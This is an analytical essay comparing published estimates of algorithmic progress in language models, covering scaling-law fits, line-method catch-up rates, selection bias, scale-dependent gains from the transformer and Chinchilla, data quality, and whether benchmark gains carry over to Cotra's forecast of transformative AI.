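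The alternative is to use all the models at once, including the ones that set no records. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. For language models, a standard version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's error in predicting the next word (the "loss", so lower is better), N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants to fit. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

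This equation has no time in it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, add time by treating better algorithms as if they were extra parameters and extra data:

L = E + A / (N × e^(a×t))^α + B / (D × e^(b×t))^β

Here t is the number of years since some reference date, and a and b are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. After one year, a model performs as well as an older model with e^a times the parameters and e^b times the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the yearly gain is

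g = e^a × e^b = e^(a+b)

and the halving time is ln 2 / (a + b) years. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, for example, g is 2.7 and the halving time is 8.3 months.

The fit produces β, which describes how much extra data helps, and β × b, the speed at which the data term shrinks from year to year. Dividing β × b by β gives b. If the fitted β is too low, scale looks less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress looks too fast.

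*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth that isn't explained by more labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise measured as the part of AI's improvement that isn't explained by more compute, so any error in accounting for compute becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

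### Images and early language models

Erdil and Besiroglu used their preferred method, based on scaling laws, to estimate that the compute requirement in image recognition halved about every nine months. Epoch AI, which used this estimate in its forecasting model, gives an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or halving times of 5 to 15 months. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, which is just outside this interval and so probably understated the rate of progress even in image recognition.

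For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and their own tests. About 231 had all the information the equation needs. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the tests measure how well they predict text from Wikipedia and from a collection called Penn Treebank. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

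The interval widened after a later update to the data. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which is a halving time of about 2 to 21 months for the compute required.

There are other reasons for caution. A halving time of about eight months implies that algorithms improved around 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but that figure is an extrapolation. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough computation to make the comparison possible. Data from before 2017 are sparse. Developers also scaled up their models while they improved their algorithms, so it is hard to separate the two effects when fitting the data.

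The study also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers turn the model into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from post-training.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

These methods measure slightly different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) separates catch-up progress, which Hernandez and Brown measured, from frontier progress, which is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model has reached before.

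The line method measures catch-up progress, which is fairly easy to observe because both the original model and the later models that match it with less compute exist. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to train small models with the old methods, work out how performance rises with compute, and extrapolate. The scaling-law method attempts something similar with existing models.

Catch-up progress is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can use distillation and already knows that the capability is possible. But Scher also argues that algorithms could matter more at the frontier. If extra compute has diminishing returns there, matching a better algorithm through scale alone would take an enormous amount of compute. Cotra's forecast depends on the frontier rate, but most of the data are about catch-up progress.

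### What newer models show

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability C to training computation F:

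C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training method. The estimate used three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain was therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

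Twelve models are weak evidence for this number, because a small change in k changes the result a lot. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which implies a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a factor of 20. Across families, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Other ways of analysing the same data give other answers:

- One value of k for all models, whatever their training method, gives 2.7 times a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit credits compute with both.
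- An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 40).
- The line method gives a median of 10 times a year over ten bands of capability, with results from 2 to 400.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, it rises with roughly the 0.45th power of training compute. Without better algorithms, compute would have had to grow almost 14-fold a year to produce the whole trend. If compute grew about fourfold a year, better algorithms must account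 for the remaining factor of three to four. The paper estimates that algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

This estimate includes at least some of the gains from post-training, which is an advantage over Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure. But it rests on only two model families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. The estimate also depends heavily on the measure of capability. On the combined index, the same two families give rates of 8 and 20 times a year.

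Scher got the highest numbers, using the line method. He scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in required compute per year, a halving time of about three months. An average weighted toward the levels with better data gives a 57-fold fall per year, a halving time of about two months.

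As a sanity check, Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was more capable but took only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10^24 for the older one. That elevenfold saving is equivalent to about 47-fold per year, though a pair of models picked for being unusually efficient doesn't establish a trend. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports gains of about 1 to 10 times a year at equal compute from other comparisons within the Qwen family.

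Scher is also cautious about the estimate of 57. Considering the rest of the literature, he expects catch-up progress of about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train one. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked only at models that anyone can download and host, whose prices should be close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices as well left a fall of about a factor of 3 a year. The price of running a model can fall even when training compute doesn't, because a developer can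 make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Berg (2025), estimates the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Berg found that GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, would have needed around ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. This one-time gain equals about two years of progress at 3 times a year, and estimates that cover only pre-training leave it out.

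Some of these numbers agree suspiciously well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 7½ months from *The Price of Progress*, and 6 months from a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. I wouldn't expect these to be equal even if all three were correct, because the first is about predicting text up to 2023 and the second is about running costs.

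### A few models can decide the slope

The line method can give very wrong estimates when two similar models come out close together. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points falls fivefold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. The drop is that steep because xAI used much more compute than OpenAI for a
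similar model.

Scher's data contain milder cases. At an index score of 45, the slope is 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 was the first model on the list to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a slope of over 3,000, because the line covers only about seven months. At a score of 10, only three models define the line, and the result ranged from 1.2 to 10 million times a year depending on which one Scher left out.

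A commenter on the post argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both known for using a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the commenter withdrew that objection. The median seems fairly insensitive to single outliers.

This method is vulnerable to errors that all push the estimate in the same direction. It picks the model with the lowest compute at each capability level, so it also tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year, partly because of two wrong entries in the database. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for these benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are.

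### Better algorithms and bigger training runs may go together

The scaling-law method has a different weakness, which is that the equation above assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. This is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if the quality of a developer's algorithms affects how much data or compute it chooses to use.

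If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The fit includes data but not algorithm quality, so it attributes both effects to data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The errors reverse if developers with better algorithms scale up less because their models already lead the market. Large datasets then go with worse algorithms, so data looks less useful than it is and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the direction of the error always follows this pattern. It is unclear which situation is closer to reality.

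To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. He simulated the models' results by assuming that data efficiency truly grew 45% a year and adding hidden differences between developers, then fitted the usual equation. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how large he made the hidden differences, so only the rough size of the effect is meaningful.

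Some evidence suggests that the real estimate overstates progress. In experiments that vary the data and hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole gap, they overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting the full estimate by the same factor would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years, longer than any Cotra assumed.

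I don't think the correction is that large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Their 2025 study also offers a partial check, because models within one family share their algorithms, which removes this problem from the estimate of k. The ordinary regression, which is subject to the bias, gave 20 times a year, compared with 6 times from the model families, so it overstated the growth rate by a factor of 1.7 rather than nine. But the check relies on the same twelve Llama models, and only an experiment that assigns compute and algorithms independently would settle the question.

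### Compute that nobody counts

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so most studies count only pre-training compute. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, its model looks twice as efficient as it is. Scher thinks that post-training took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in his data, with exceptions such as Grok 4. A study that measures only how well models predict text can also underestimate progress, because it leaves out what post-training achieves.

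The direct evidence on post-training is poor. Epoch AI's newsletter lists an Anthropic estimate of 3 times a year, which Anthropic calls informal and doesn't explain. It also lists an earlier study that found gains of 5 to 30 times from individual techniques, without a yearly rate.

Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they use more computation per answer. Scher estimates that running the index cost about $38 for the newer Qwen model and $3.40 for the older one. This higher running cost offset part of the elevenfold saving in training.

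### The estimates as halving times

Given these problems, Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, which includes post-training, is a judgement based on all the evidence rather than a calculation. One reason he trusts its rough size is a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which implies 2- to 5-fold a year and doesn't depend on a large dataset or a fitted line.

Newer work hasn't narrowed the range. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *AI software progress*, includes no later estimate of the yearly rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) still finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

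Even so, none of the central estimates is close to Cotra's range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the 30% a year she assumed with a measured 200%, which is itself among the lower measurements. Part of the gap arises because Cotra deliberately lengthened the measured halving time of 16 months, but that starting figure was already longer than the three to nine months found in most later studies.

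| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | Transformative AI | 1.2–1.4× | 24–42 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 9 | 5–15 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, pre-training only | 2.7× | 8.4 | 4.5–14; 2–21 after the data update |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), Llama families | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 | 2.1 to no progress |
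| Ho and colleagues (2025), one k for all models | Combined benchmarks | 2.7× | 8.4 | 4.4–87 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | Combined benchmarks | 20× | 2.8 | 2.3–4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), line method | Combined benchmarks, catch-up | 10× | 3.6 | 1.4–12 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 6.6 | 2.3–12 |
| Scher, median | Combined benchmarks, catch-up | 16× | 3.0 | none given |
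| Scher, weighted average | Combined benchmarks, catch-up | 57× | 2.1 | none given |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up | 20× | 2.8 | 1.6–12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running models | 3× | 7.6 | none given |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 3.6 | 2.1–12 |

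## Can one halving time describe gains that depend on scale and data?

Cotra's formula lowers an anchor's compute requirement by the same factor each year, however large the requirement is. This works if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor. But some of the largest recorded gains seem to come from changes that made capability rise faster with compute, and others from better training data.

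### When the line gets steeper

The part of a language model's loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of training compute. Call it a₁ × C^(−b₁) for an old algorithm and a₂ × C^(−b₂) for a new one. If a developer trains a model with the new algorithm and C FLOP, matching it with the old algorithm takes C_old FLOP, where

a₁ × C_old^(−b₁) = a₂ × C^(−b₂).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

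gain = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When b₂ is larger, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these constants for the transformer and for the LSTM, the standard network design for language before the transformer replaced it. (Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*.) In their revised version of November 2026, the LSTM has a₁ = 39.7 and b₁ = 0.067, and a modern transformer has a₂ = 86.2 and b₂ = 0.093. The formula then becomes

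gain = 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.388.

| Compute for the transformer (FLOP) | Compute for an equally good LSTM (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6× |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37× |
| 10^19 | 2 × 10^21 | 220× |
| 10^21 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,300× |
| 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 7,900× |

Only the first row lies in the range where the researchers trained both designs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. Below about 10^13 FLOP the formula gives a gain of less than one, so the LSTM would be the better choice.

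If developers trained larger transformers each year without improving the design, comparing each year's largest model with an LSTM would still show steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect for a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, a halving time of 17 months, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

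### Two changes behind most of the gain

The study aimed to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated in 2024. It began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the researchers swapped each modern component for an older one, retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

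Each component improved efficiency by less than a factor of four. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, improved efficiency by 87%. A newer way of encoding word order added 44%, and a newer activation function added 17%. Learning-rate schedules differed in efficiency by less than 5%.

Even these gains overlapped. If they multiplied, reverting four components together should have reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. At about 10^15 FLOP, the entire switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 6.3, or 7.9 in the revision. The total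 was still below 100 after they added estimates from the literature for innovations they hadn't tested.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP overall, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs. The transformer's advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its slope, which was 0.089 with 2017-era components and 0.093 for the modern version.

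They derived a second scale-dependent gain mathematically. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of their extra compute into more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow equally. The older advice wastes little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones. By the study's formula, switching to equal growth cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 7 at 10^23.

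In the first version of the study, all the changes between 2017 and 2025 came to a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM when extrapolated to training runs of around 10^23 FLOP. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows that most of the 21,400-fold gain depends on growing compute. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain shrinks to 155-fold, and the halving time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from one change, the switch to the transformer.

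### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The slopes come from runs far smaller than the ones they are meant to explain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude and the slopes might change over that range.

The revised version tests how much this matters. Its central estimate for the largest runs of 2023 is a 3,360-fold gain, down from 6,930 in the first version. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the slope changes while the coefficients stay fixed, the gain ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh because it also changes the predictions where the researchers have data, but even the first range covers almost two orders of magnitude.

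The slopes may also reflect how well the researchers tuned each design. Many groups have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. The data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) also affect the slope. The Chinchilla study found a transformer slope of 0.154, well above 0.093.

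Other errors probably go in the opposite direction. The study treats mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two later papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. They disagree about the size, but both find that the gain grows with scale.

Better-controlled evidence shows that changing a model's design can change the slope of its scaling curve. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that gain extra layers partway through training. They tuned the scaling recipe separately for each design, so that the effects of poor settings wouldn't be mistaken for a worse slope. Growing the model reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. A test run with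 eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit matched the predicted curve, and the reduction there was 1.8-fold. They project a 2.7-fold reduction at 10^25 FLOP.

This gain rises by only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles. Chen and colleagues also note that most improvements give the same gain at every scale. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes training about 1.4 times as compute-efficient as the usual optimiser at both small and large scales. The transformer's advantage may have grown unusually fast with scale, which would make it a poor guide to the typical innovation.

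The data behind the earlier estimates can't settle how common such changes in slope are. When Ho and colleagues let the slopes in their 2024 equation change over time, it predicted held-out models almost as well as the version with fixed slopes. Their preferred equation gave a factor of 7.2 for the transformer, and nearly the same number at 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, because its slope was constant by assumption. A commenter on a post by Steven Byrnes pointed out that a dataset with models of different sizes from the same year should in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute, though the correlation between the two makes the result very noisy.

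### The case for data

Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The two models aren't very different in design. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that such gains come mostly from the training data.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of text written by other AI models (synthetic data), aimed at mathematics, programming and factual questions. Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two firms that supply this work each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

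Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute fixed, as a direct test. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. It trained models on every combination of seven training recipes, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

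Those two factors multiply to 44, but switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest reduced the compute needed by only about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. The compute savings must overlap, although the experimenters found that the effects on benchmark scores were mostly independent. A gain of 1.57-fold a year is a halving time of 18 months, much longer than most estimates from large models.

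The experiment probably overstates the role of data at large scales. Careful filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has little capacity to spare for low-quality text. A large model can absorb such text, and may do worse if filtering leaves so little data that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also make large training runs stable, which doesn't help runs too small to become unstable. On the other hand, nearly all the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, and the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written answers, the sources that Millidge emphasises.

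Steven Byrnes gives a similar account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts data in a separate category, along with three others:

- methods that let models handle long texts, which he thinks are important but can't quantify
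- optimisations for particular hardware, which lower costs but don't reduce the FLOP count and eventually hit a ceiling
- changes such as reasoning, which he doesn't think an efficiency factor describes well

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. On that split, algorithms and data together would have cut the compute needed 40-fold, a halving time of about 16 months.

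In reply, one commenter disputed his categories, arguing that post-training and reasoning do count as efficiency because a small model with them can match a larger one without them. This objection is fair for a forecast, which depends on how much compute a capability takes, whatever the method. Another commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A co-author replied that the study deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023.

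The same critic noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. The critic took this as evidence for better algorithms. Byrnes answered that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison shows that a developer's methods and data can matter more than two years of general progress, but not which of the two explains Gopher's advantage.

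A steeper line is the better explanation for the estimates based on loss, and training data is the better explanation for the fast rates on benchmarks. Better training data only slightly improves loss on the fixed collections of text used in Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, but data that resembles a benchmark's questions raises scores on that benchmark. Neither explanation covers everything. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which a steeper line alone can't explain.

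### The larger model's compute

Distillation produces some of the largest savings. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model from Google, and used 3% of its training compute. A database of models records a 33-fold improvement, but a developer starting from nothing has to train both models, which takes 103% of BERT's compute.

Synthetic data can hide compute in the same way. The usual estimate of training compute leaves out the compute used to generate the text with another model and to train that other model.

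Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about whether distillation can produce a continuing trend. The commenter argued that inventing distillation gives a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that a better teacher model allows a smaller student model to reach the same score. If so, the model size needed for an existing capability keeps falling as long as the largest models keep improving. But that trend depends on someone continuing to pay for larger models.

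Distillation can't be the whole explanation for fast measured progress, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find high rates.

### Which way the forecast is wrong

Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress and affordable compute as independent trends. If larger training runs create part of the measured algorithmic progress, that part should slow down when compute growth does. The 17-month halving time in the LSTM comparison corresponds to compute growing 4.2-fold a year. In Cotra's forecast, compute grows by 0.9 doublings a year until spending reaches its ceiling, and by 0.44 afterwards. At those rates, the halving time for the same scale-dependent gain would be more than three years before the ceiling and almost seven after it.

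The anchors start from the compute that 2020 algorithms would need. Those algorithms already include the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM can't lower the requirement again. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's halving times with a fast rate measured since 2012 therefore counts some of the transformer's benefit twice and gets dates that are too early. Gains from distillation, and from data filtering that stops helping at large scale, make this error larger.

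Future inventions could have the opposite effect. Suppose someone finds a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, with the same constants. In a trial at 10^17 FLOP, it would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 37. At the medium-horizon anchor's median, the formula gives a millionfold cut, from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 3 × 10^28. Measurements at today's scales would not reveal a gain of that size in advance, and a forecast that used the 37-fold figure would predict transformative AI far too late.

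The first error has better support. Forethought's calculation, the experiment with recipes and datasets, and Byrnes's split of the nanochat saving give halving times between 13 and 18 months at small scales. These are close to the 16 months Cotra started from, but shorter than the two to three and a half years she chose. The second error depends on future inventions, and Forethought concludes that past scale-dependence could justify expecting either slower or faster progress.

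The effect of a steeper line also depends on the anchor. If the gain from growing a model during training kept rising at the rate Chen and colleagues project, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 4 at the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP, 8 at the medium-horizon anchor and 16 at the evolution anchor's 10^41. Such gains would be a reason, besides Cotra's own, to assume faster progress for the higher anchors.

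## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to transformative AI?

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure how fast the compute requirement for one is falling. A forecaster has to borrow the rate from something else. If the compute needed to match an old benchmark score falls by some factor each year, the forecaster assumes that the compute needed for transformative AI falls by the same factor. This works only if five things hold:

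- A model that matches the old score really has the ability behind it.
- The same methods reduce the cost of every other ability that transformative AI needs, at about the same pace.
- Progress towards targets far beyond today's models is as fast as progress on targets that some model has already reached.
- Transformative AI comes from improved versions of the methods that researchers have measured.
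- The model itself takes up nearly all the computation in training, so that nothing else, such as simulating a world for it to act in, adds much to the total.

Cotra doubted that progress on narrow benchmarks would fully carry over to transformative AI, so she assumed longer halving times for compute requirements than those measured. Some of her critics think even the measured rates may be too slow, because harder targets and new methods can bring larger gains.

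### Tuning models to the test

Cotra's first reason was that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model. Some changes that raise a benchmark score will help only with that benchmark.

Developers of language models can also train on material that resembles the test questions, which may raise scores without making the model more useful. Anson Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models generalise to some extent, though he can't say precisely how far.

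Cotra's numbers are justified only if most of the measured progress fails to carry over to transformative AI. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, or one order of magnitude. Cotra's fastest halving time, two years, is a gain of 1.41 times a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. For the two to agree, 85% of the measured progress, in orders of magnitude, must fail to carry over. If the measured rate is 3 times a year, the share is 68%. Even if only half of Ho's estimate carried over, or half an order of magnitude a year, the halving time would be about seven months.

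The choice of tests can also exaggerate progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher notes that his index leans towards recent benchmarks and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Almost no developer trained for such tasks two years earlier, so older models score badly on them however efficient they are. Scher defends the index because he wants to know what it will cost to do the tasks people care about now, which is also a reasonable aim for a forecast of transformative AI. This pattern also suggests that models could improve rapidly at tasks developers neglect today once someone starts training for them, though gains from such a low starting point may not last.

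Even a perfect test's scores would be hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the relationship between a score and what we care about could have almost any shape. An autopilot is useless until it handles nearly every case correctly, so only the last fraction of a percent matters. But a model that attempts scientific breakthroughs might be transformative even if it rarely succeeds. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids part of this problem, because forecasters don't have to decide how much ten extra points matter. They still don't know which score corresponds to a transformative model.

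### When one component lags

Cotra's other reason for expecting slower progress was that a transformative model may need several partly independent abilities. For example, training might have two components that each require 10^30 FLOP at first, with the compute needed halving every 8 months for one and every 3 years for the other.

| Years | Fast component (FLOP) | Slow component (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Total fall |
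|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^30 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^30 | 1× |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 3.7× |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 7.9× |
| 9 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 16× |

After nine years, the fast component needs about 11,600 times less compute, but the total has fallen only 16-fold, an average of one halving every 2.25 years. The decline slows from one halving about every 1.6 years over the first three years to one about every three years by the end, when the fast component makes up less than 0.1% of the total. A researcher who measured only the fast component would report a halving time of 8 months throughout.

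So a halving time within Cotra's range is compatible with much faster measured progress, as long as some essential component improves more slowly. The result depends on how much compute the slow component requires at the start. If it started at 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^30, the total would fall about 760-fold in nine years, a halving time of 11 months.

The example also assumes that the two components' compute requirements add up and that developers don't respond to the imbalance between them. In practice, a developer who saw one component take up almost all the compute would move researchers to it, and its halving time might shorten. A single network may also reuse what it learns for one ability when it learns another.

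The slow component might be training data, which doesn't get cheaper when algorithms improve. Readers debated this in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a defence of Cotra's method. One argued that language models were a fortunate case, because people had already written huge amounts of text that a model could learn to predict, and that nobody knew what the equivalent would be for transformative AI. Another replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to have 2,000 trained professionals build data and training environments for five years, at $100,000 a year each. The first reader doubted that this would work for the hardest tasks, since the familiar successes are the cases where data was easy to create. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend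 billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Harder targets and new abilities

Progress may also be faster than benchmarks show. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a fixed benchmark misses qualitative improvements, where a new method produces an ability that no earlier model had. For example, measuring how much less compute a network needs to match AlexNet at labelling photographs doesn't capture the arrival of the first model that could write a working program.

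In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. He thinks Cotra's starting figure was too slow because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

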